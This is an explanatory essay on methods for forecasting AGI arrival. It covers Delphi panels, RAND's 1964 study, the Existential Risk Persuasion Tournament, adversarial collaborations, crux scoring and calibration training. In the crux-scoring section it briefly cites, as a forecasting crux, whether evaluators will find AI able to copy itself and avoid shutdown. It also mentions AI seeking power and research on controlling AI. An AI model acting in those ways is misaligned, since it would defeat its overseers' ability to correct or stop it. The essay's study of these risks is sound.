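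Events can also change people's minds between rounds. Gordon and Helmer's panel on war prevention gave lower probabilities of a major war in January 1964 than in June 1963. None of those who answered both times raised their ten-year figure, and Gordon and Helmer thought the news of those seven months caused the decline. News would also shift the estimates in a Delphi on AI that took seven months, probably to a greater degree.

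### Whether the second answer is better

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments that RAND ran in 1968, mostly with university students. The questions were about almanac-style facts, so the researchers knew the answers. Face-to-face discussion made the group's answer worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback improved it more often than not. People changed their estimates more when they were further from the group median, as conformity would predict. But they also changed them more when they were further from the true answer, which nobody had shown them, so people who were badly wrong seem to have had some sense of it.

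The main reason to think Delphi might improve accuracy is that the participants who know most may keep their estimates while the others move towards them, which would bring the group's answer closer to the truth. If everyone is equally ignorant, the estimates will only converge around where the group started.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental record in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and again in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and tied in the rest. This is a decent record, but a count of wins doesn't measure how big the improvements were. Most of the studies also used students and simplified procedures, often with no exchange of reasons.

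The comparison with a simple average matters because individual experts can look more accurate after a Delphi even when the group has learned nothing. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + variance between them

Suppose AGI arrives in 2045. The five first-round dates above have a mean of 2049.4 and a variance of about 491, so their average squared error is about 510. If each expert then moves three-eighths of the way towards the mean, the variance falls to about 192 and the average squared error falls by more than half, to about 211. The panel's mean is still 2049.4, so a government that had averaged the first-round answers would have had the same forecast months earlier.

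In 1996, Rowe and Wright tested which kind of feedback helps by comparing panels that saw only a median, panels that saw other people's estimates with reasons, and panels that answered again without any feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but the changes they made tended to be for the better, and they improved the most. Convergence is therefore not a reliable sign that a Delphi has succeeded.

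Some researchers have tested conformity directly by giving panels false feedback. In a Delphi on teacher education around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told the panel that it had rated an item high when it had rated it low. In the next round, the panel rated the item well above average. Mary Scheibe and her colleagues also found that answers moved towards false feedback, in an experiment reported in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), edited by Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff. *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), a review by Fred Woudenberg, found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other ways of using judgement, and attributed the consensus mainly to pressure from the group statistics.

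Woudenberg reviewed some of the same literature as Rowe and Wright, and they disagree partly about how to count weak studies. A fair conclusion is that Delphi probably improves modestly on a plain average when the feedback contains reasons, and that the degree of convergence is almost no evidence of whether it has done so.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, is the most relevant test of IDEA. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group answers were almost always more accurate than individual answers. Discussion and a second estimate improved both, partly by removing ambiguity in the questions. Fewer studies have tested SHELF against known answers.

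None of this evidence comes from forecasts that look decades ahead. On an almanac question, somebody in the group may half-remember the answer, and on a reef survey, somebody may know last year's figures. No one has comparable knowledge about the date of AGI. Experts could still use Delphi rounds to share relevant facts and clear up misreadings, but the mechanism Dalkey found, in which better-informed people stick to their estimates, is much weaker if nobody can tell who is better informed.

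### Manufactured consensus and structured dissent

Sackman, who also worked for RAND, judged conventional Delphi by the standards of experimental social science in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He concluded that it was unreliable and unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with properly designed questionnaires. In his book *Delphi Critique*, he calls agreement produced by the procedure itself "specious consensus".

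Gordon and Helmer had anticipated the complaint. They wrote that Delphi subjects people only to a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting does, and that dissenters can always state their reasons, so the group dismisses an extreme view only if its holder fails to justify it. They conceded that in practice they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and given the panel a chance to criticise those reasons, even if it took another round. They also listed comparing social pressure with persuasive reasoning as a topic for future research, so Delphi's inventors did not think they knew why their panels converged.

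The 1977 paper *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues for judging a forecast by how well it separates genuine from avoidable uncertainty, which is a better standard than consensus. In the invented round, the confusion about manual trades and the ignorance about power stations were avoidable. D's doubt about whether AGI would come before 2055 was genuine as far as anyone could tell, but the procedure still removed it.

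Several designs are meant to preserve such doubts. In a policy Delphi, which Turoff developed around 1970, the organisers recruit people from opposing sides and look for the strongest case for each side rather than agreement. Panelists rate individual claims as well as the overall question. For AGI, they might rate how likely AI is to manage projects lasting several months by 2030, or how much a chip shortage would matter. If panelists who expect AGI early rate a claim differently from those who expect it late, that claim is a good candidate for a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change somebody's forecast.

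Scheibe and her colleagues suggested ending the rounds when the distribution of answers becomes stable, whatever its shape, so a study can finish with two camps. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, had already noted that in a few Delphi studies the answers gathered around two separate values, as if there were two schools of thought. The median, the usual summary, is misleading in such cases. If six experts say 2030, 2031, 2032, 2068, 2070 and 2072, the median is 2050, which is 18 years from the closest answer. Petri Tapio's "disaggregative policy Delphi" of 2003 uses a statistical method called cluster analysis to group similar answers, then builds a separate scenario from each group.

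Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AGI, arguing that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". They want forecasters to find out whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. Reporting clusters would be an easy first step, but the panel must be large enough, because with only five experts almost any gap between estimates looks like a division between schools of thought.

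### What RAND's panel said about machine intelligence

Gordon and Helmer's study, the best-known Delphi, included a question about machine intelligence. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and divided them into six panels on subjects from space travel to automation. The panels weren't very independent, since 42 of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies each time. Respondents spread their probability over future periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year in which each person's total reached 50%, much as analysts do with AI surveys today.

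The automation panel first had to date "computing machines becoming the most significant source of intelligence on earth". At least a quarter of the panel effectively answered "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording caused much of the disagreement, so they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's argument for an earlier date, that researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half shrank to 1984–2000.

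No machine could do this in 2000. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, though it couldn't take the parts that used pictures. So the event came in the 2020s at the earliest, more than twenty years after the panel's final range ended. The previous round's range was much closer because it ran to 2025, but after the last round of feedback the panel moved the late end back to 2000.

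The panel received the definition and the argument in the same questionnaire, so it is hard to say why its estimates converged. Gordon and Helmer had the same difficulty with other items, where the panel's membership had also changed, and could only conjecture that sharper wording had helped. In summing up, they included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the world in 2000 without mentioning the dissenting quarter of the panel, who had given dates of 2000 or later.

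One bad miss doesn't discredit a method, and this one came during a period of general optimism about AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's guess in 1962 that machines would set off explosive progress in science by about 1978. Panelists who share an outlook will converge on estimates that reflect it. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the wider study with several successes, including oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automated translation, but doesn't score the accuracy of the predicted dates.

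The population panel made an equally large mistake in the opposite direction. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It expected roughly 8 billion in 2100, which the world reached about 80 years early. The middle half of the panel's forecasts all lay below a simple continuation of the past trend. Gordon and Helmer wondered at the time whether the panel would have stayed so confident if it had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

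Rounds of feedback don't always produce agreement. Two panels estimated when people would be able to extend their intelligence by linking their brains directly to a computer. The middle half of the science panel's estimates ran from 1990 to "never", and the middle half of the automation panel's ran from 1985 to 2600. Readers could at least see from the published ranges that the experts had no common view.

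### Delphi exercises on AI since then

AI researchers took up the Delphi method early. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) describes a Delphi in which AI experts estimated when various AI products would exist as prototypes and when companies would sell them. The paper also reproduced results on human-level AI from a separate, one-off poll of 67 computer scientists. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of them expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

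Surveys have been the main way of estimating arrival dates ever since. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted 19 of them by 2022, the earliest from 1972. It also followed up with people first surveyed in 2016, which shows how their views changed over time but not how they respond to other people's arguments.

Recent Delphi studies on AI have mostly covered topics other than arrival dates. Ross Gruetzemacher, who led the 2018 survey on shares of paid tasks, later ran one with Florian Dorner and others for *Forecasting AI progress: A research agenda* (2021). The experts considered which questions and methods deserved priority in AI forecasting. They gave high priority to how to validate forecasts that have only partly come due, which is a problem for every AGI date discussed here. In 2024 the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, published a Delphi on how governments should regulate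 AGI. It used a "real-time" format, in which people can return and revise their answers at any point.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues split cyberattacks into steps and used a Delphi process to estimate how much AI systems with particular test scores would help attackers at each one. They published the detailed estimates partly so that other experts could see exactly where they disagreed. Forecasts of arrival dates would benefit from the same approach, because experts who disagree by sixty years about when AGI will arrive may disagree by only two or three years about most of the steps leading to it.

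As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full modern Delphi on the arrival date of AGI, one with a fixed definition, anonymous answers, reasons in the feedback and at least two rounds. This is surprising because the method is over seventy years old and its inventors put a version of the question to their own panel. The slow pace of the rounds may be part of the explanation. If rounds were two months apart, as in 1963, panelists would base their last forecasts on different AI systems from their first, but a modern team could run all the rounds online in two or three weeks. The closest thing so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose participants saw one another's forecasts and reasons before revising their own, but also argued directly in teams.

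## What happened when forecasters debated AI with one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put experts and superforecasters in the same teams and paid them to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 59 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers must be the wrong way round, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about human extinction from AI.

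### Four months of paid persuasion

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds argued with each other.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and everyone could revise one last time.

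The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants could also win prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and their scores depended on how close those predictions were. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This result is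 encouraging, but it can't show that the method works for events decades away.

McCluskey (2023), one of the superforecasters, worried in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the rule encouraged groupthink, because evidence that is hard to put into words won't persuade the people whose answers count. McCluskey remembers the organisers comparing each forecast with the median of other participants' forecasts. If Hadshar is right that participants predicted others' forecasts in separate answers, the problem is smaller, since a participant with an unusual view could still score well by predicting that nobody else would share it.

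### What the XPT's participants said about AGI

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. If Bostrom said nothing clear, a panel of experts would guess what he would say. Like LEAP's later vote, this method relies on someone's judgement instead of a list of tests, and it doesn't cover some unusual cases. McCluskey asked what would happen if experts dropped "AGI" as a confused term, or if an AI catastrophe killed everyone who could judge. One team raised Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, whose operators might not let us build AGI.

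A second question did use tests. It asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. These were the final medians:

| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Date of "advanced AI" |
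|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–34 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts (12–24) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only (5–9) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Linear interpolation between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 implies that superforecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2077, and experts by about 2056. After months of discussion, the groups were still roughly 20 years apart on this question and 14 years apart on the other.

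The superforecasters moved closer to one another. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and that of their AGI probabilities fell by 42%. Both rose among the AI experts, by 35% for advanced AI and 207% for AGI. Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, so one changed answer could produce a rise about that large. For example, if five people say 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the last one switches to 82%, the standard deviation triples.

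After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a survey with no payment for accuracy and no teamwork. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. A straight line through the answers to the tournament question, which required Bostrom's approval, gives about 42% by the same year. These estimates for nominally the same event differ threefold, but the definition wasn't the only change, since the survey also had more than twice as many superforecasters as the tournament question.

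Some of the survey answers were also inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The median expert gave 16% and 10%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so many people must have contradicted themselves within the same questionnaire, even after four months of forecasting practice. It seems fair to treat a gap of a few points between groups as noise.

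### Few changed minds, and one change in the wrong direction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. McCluskey noticed some convergence on the danger from AI, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters were also becoming more sceptical.

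The AI experts sharply lowered their forecast for the cost of the computing power used in the largest AI experiment in 2030. McCluskey reports that they began at $10 billion and ended at $180 million, near the superforecasters. As far as anyone can tell in 2026, they moved in the wrong direction, though a Delphi study would have recorded the convergence as its best result. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted in 2023 that, according to a leak, GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train, already more than the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for 2024. Sarma and colleagues now name training runs of $10 billion or more as the evidence to watch next.

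Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction risk. Hadshar gives the final medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. When the follow-up survey asked for the same risk assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters said 1% and AI experts 6%. Among people who gave both forecasts, the experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it.

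### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Most of the experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in effective altruism. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other, held video calls and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

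The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments they heard during the project.

On arrival dates the two groups gave these medians:

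| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of "powerful AI", better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first row shows agreement in one sense, since nobody in this dispute is relying on powerful AI being impossible. But 2100 is so far off that someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could give the same answer. The second row shows a gap of 405 years on a different event. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need physical abilities to have severe effects, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people even after AI could do most cognitive work. The institute says it needs more research on why the sceptics expect such a long delay between powerful AI and AI in charge.

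The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group's median probability of a bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Their disagreement about risk was partly about how soon the harm would come, since the concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it over the millennium.

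The institute also found that the two groups accepted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A reader of the report suggested that this difference may not be one of temperament, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while others can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

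### How to score a crux

To find out whether a question is a good crux, the organisers need three numbers from each person besides their current forecast: how likely a "yes" is, what they would believe after a "yes", and what they would believe after a "no". One of the strongest cruxes in the 2023 project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. With invented figures for two people, the sum goes like this:

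| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk forecast today | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 20% | |
| Risk forecast if yes | 26% | 0.6% | 25.4 points |
| Risk forecast if no | 16% | 0.1% | 15.9 points |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they assign to each condition, must average to their current forecast. For the concerned forecaster, 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20, and for the sceptic, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

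A "yes" would widen the gap between these two forecasters, because it would raise the concerned forecaster's estimate by far more percentage points than the other's. A "no" would narrow the gap by almost four points. An onlooker who takes the midpoint of their views and gives "yes" a 30% chance should expect a gap of 0.3 × 25.4 + 0.7 × 15.9, or about 18.8 points. That is one point, or roughly 5%, narrower than the current gap.

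The real project achieved about that much. Resolving one of its top cruxes would be expected to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median members of the two groups.

Good cruxes are hard to find because a question can only be expected to narrow a disagreement if the two sides also disagree about its answer. If both people thought "yes" equally likely, the expected narrowing would be exactly zero (provided the concerned forecaster stays the more worried one either way), because any narrowing after one answer would be offset, on average, by widening after the other. The two sides mostly agreed about near-term AI progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes the XPT's organisers as finding "little or no separation" between the groups on three AI benchmarks for 2030. In the 2023 project, too, near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes.

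A question can still be worth asking if one person would learn a lot from the answer. The concerned forecaster above expects to move by 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe will happen, she would expect to move by 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 points, so on this simple measure the METR question is 15% as informative as the oracle. By its own measure, the institute found that at least half of the people in each group had some question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle. The best cruxes mostly differed between the groups, with the concerned group's about whether research on controlling AI would succeed and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups also gave a high rating to the question of whether their own peers would change their minds.

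The same calculation works for arrival dates, with "AGI by 2040" in place of the catastrophe. The method would probably be more useful there, because most forecasts of AGI by 2040 are not tiny, and a single result could move both sides' forecasts by several percentage points.

### One definition, three people and 36 years

The cleanest test of whether differing definitions cause the disagreement is *AI Timelines*, a written discussion published on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. The participants were Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question, and they agreed to forecast the same event, the point at which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40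 (2063).

This definition removes most of the ambiguity that usually leads forecasters to answer different questions. It excludes physical work and covers what AI could do, not what employers would adopt. Forecasters may still imagine different jobs as the hardest of the "99% of remote jobs", but that seems unlikely to explain much of the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

Much of the discussion was about learning. People pick up a new job by doing it, and the three disagreed about how far language models were from doing the same, and about whether skills learned in training would carry over to work very unlike the training data. Kokotajlo thought the models of 2023 mainly needed to become reliable agents on longer tasks, which companies were already working on. Erdil expected more obstacles, some of which nobody could yet name, and thought that overcoming them would take much more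 computing power. Cotra's view was between theirs. She took Kokotajlo's shorter route seriously but doubted that training on short tasks would prepare a system for long ones.

They also disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do every remote job, and about spending. Companies were increasing their spending on training too fast to keep it up much beyond the decade. A forecaster who thinks this burst will be enough to reach the threshold gives an early date, while one who thinks it will fall short has to assume slower growth afterwards and gives a date decades later. A moderate disagreement about how hard the problem is can therefore become a large difference in years, which may be why the three medians are so unevenly spaced.

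The organisers chose only three people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the group is not a representative sample. The exchange does show that well-informed people can use the same definition, talk at length and still give dates decades apart.

A later exchange of the same kind was between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. In late 2025 members of the two teams wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, and that AI might still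 fail at mundane tasks after that. By the logic of the last table, benchmark scores therefore can't resolve much of their disagreement. The article doesn't put probabilities on the remaining disagreement, which is a pity, because these were the two best-known positions in the public debate and both teams were willing to talk.

### Three disagreements that keep coming back

Sarma and colleagues sort the disputes over AGI into three cruxes, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. These closely match the disagreements in the debates above, though the researchers didn't derive them from those debates.

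Forecasters disagree about whether current methods will scale to general ability. One side points out that the relationship between computing power and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and sees no reason for it to stop. The other side says that current systems lack things that scale won't supply, such as a model of how the world works or an understanding of cause and effect, and that developers will run out of good human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A stronger version of this argument is that today's systems couldn't invent the methods that would replace them. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether the next generation of very expensive models can handle problems unlike anything in its training data.

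The XPT's teams had the same argument in 2022. One team wrote that, on the scaling hypothesis, "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI", and another called current research a dead end. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil also spent much of their time on this question. This crux matters for every definition of AGI, and it probably accounts for more of the spread in dates than the other two cruxes.

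Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI use will spread. Optimists expect very capable AI to help companies adopt it, while sceptics point to regulation, liability, robots and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. In the XPT, sceptics noted that the internet had raised economic growth much less than people had predicted. The evidence poses problems for both sides. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but a gap between apparent and actual gains remains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

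Diffusion affects the date of AGI only if the definition requires that people use AGI, so Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil could leave diffusion out of their debate.

Sarma and colleagues ask how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level. Some people expect a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months, some expect a fast but continuous climb, and others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back. Because the question, as worded, covers only the period after human-level AI arrives, the answer can't affect the arrival date. That date does depend on how much AI speeds up AI research earlier, when it can do some of the research but not all of it. Kokotajlo's group builds its forecasts around that period.

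In 2022, the argument that AI would speed up its own improvement was nearly absent from discussions of timing. Hadshar's summary of the XPT teams' reasons for early dates includes scaling, recent progress, arms races and even quantum computing, but mentions AI that improves AI only among the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues have since reported that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. This favours the people who expected acceleration, though higher spending could also explain the faster progress.

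LEAP's written reasons may also reveal these disagreements. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words from experts, superforecasters and the public to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. The forecasts themselves show the first two disagreements. On capability, experts expected 23% of the panel to call progress rapid in 2030 and 28% to call it slow, with AI stuck near its 2025 abilities. The top quarter of experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter thought they would bring in less than 10%. That share depends on both capability and how fast laboratories and regulators move.

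Experts' reasons in LEAP averaged 92 words, and superforecasters' were longer. In 92 words a panelist can name a bottleneck but can't say how many years of delay it would cause. LEAP's panelists also write for the organisers rather than for each other, so a reason that an opponent could easily refute looks as good as any other. Participants in the XPT and the smaller debates questioned each other extensively, but there were few of them.

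### Whether the participants had a fair chance to change their minds

Debate might fail to bring forecasts together because the disagreement is deep or because the debates were bad. There is a decent case for the second explanation, at least for the XPT.

McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 questions each. Participants who responded to the institute's announcement described waiting over a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the question, and working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so many of the experts had left by the time the two groups met. Those who stayed were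 outnumbered, which McCluskey suspects created mild peer pressure against their view.

McCluskey "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". That is one person's view of a small part of the tournament, but it is plausible because only five to nine AI experts answered the AGI questions. Many superforecasters assumed that the progress of 2022 was another round of hype, and McCluskey never found a way to get them to look closely. McCluskey's one success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. That person softened after reading the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. This suggests that finding the right obstacle can change someone's mind, but the work seems slow, since McCluskey thought this person probably had several more. Another participant, an expert, remembered persuading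 quite a few people, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions.

It is hard to pay people properly for forecasts about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being proved wrong is remote. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

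The 2023 collaboration addresses part of this criticism. Participants spent dozens of hours on one topic, talked by video call, and could summarise the other group's arguments well, but they barely changed their views. The exchange between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil addresses the complaint about expertise, because few people had thought more about the question. Astral Codex Ten adds that both groups in the XPT handled questions with good historical data sensibly and gave similar answers, so they weren't careless. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither had an obvious reason to defer to the other.

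The complaint about rewards is harder to dismiss, because none of these projects could offer a real prize for being right about the distant future. But weak rewards for accuracy also give participants little reason to defend a bad forecast, and XPT participants could earn money by writing something that persuaded people. I think poor design explains a good part of why the XPT's 169 participants changed their forecasts so little, but much less of why the three participants in *AI Timelines* also changed theirs so little.

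Finally, the participants may have been waiting for evidence instead of arguments. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that theory didn't persuade them but that they would respond to real demonstrations. When the institute called back a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers. The XPT's superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than its experts did, but in LEAP's spring 2026 survey the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is loose because the definitions and most of the people differ, but a few years of new AI systems seem to have done more to close that gap than four months of argument.

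## Calibration training and the weighting of experts

Months of argument changed most forecasters' views little. Another approach is to train forecasters to state their uncertainty better, or to give more weight to those who already do it well. Both need a measure of skill, and the usual starting point is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen, and about 90% of their 90% ranges will contain the true value.

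A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give little useful information. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each possible outcome, it squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), then adds up the squares. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who says 90%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, and if it doesn't, the score is 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no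 questions scores 0.5. The second rain forecaster averages 0.18 and the first 0.42. The whole difference comes from the second forecaster's ability to tell wet days from dry ones, which statisticians call resolution.

Exaggerating doesn't help. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects to score 0.42, but if they say 90% they should expect 0.50.

A single event reveals little about calibration. In 2011, forecasters in a tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied estimated the chance that a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best started near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.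 AGI will arrive at most once, so even its arrival would be little evidence of who had been well calibrated.

### What calibration training contains

Most courses start with base rates. Before considering the details of a case, the forecaster looks at how often the event happened in similar cases. Trainees also answer practice questions with known answers and get feedback. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 20 almanac facts and finds that only 12 contain the truth learns to make the ranges wider. Another exercise is to look for reasons an estimate could be wrong. An expert who gives 2032 to 2045 for AGI would have to imagine that it still hasn't arrived in 2060 and explain why. Telling people about their biases seems to help much less than practice and feedback.

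The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the first year, which began in September 2011, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, training in building scenarios, or no training. Separately, they assigned people to work alone, alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, or in teams. The probability training took about 45 minutes and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and errors such as overconfidence. Participants were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, though the most accurate appeared on public leader boards.

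Both kinds of training improved average Brier scores by about 10% in the first year. Probability training improved them by 12% in the second year, and later versions of the course improved them by 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These are good results for less than an hour of teaching. The effect lasted through each tournament year, which ran for eight to ten months, although people could reread the module whenever they liked. Because each year began with its own course, the trial doesn't show that the effect of a single course lasts four years.

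Training also reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Of the principles trained forecasters used when explaining their reasoning, comparison with similar past cases was most clearly associated with better scores, while the political science lessons made no visible difference.

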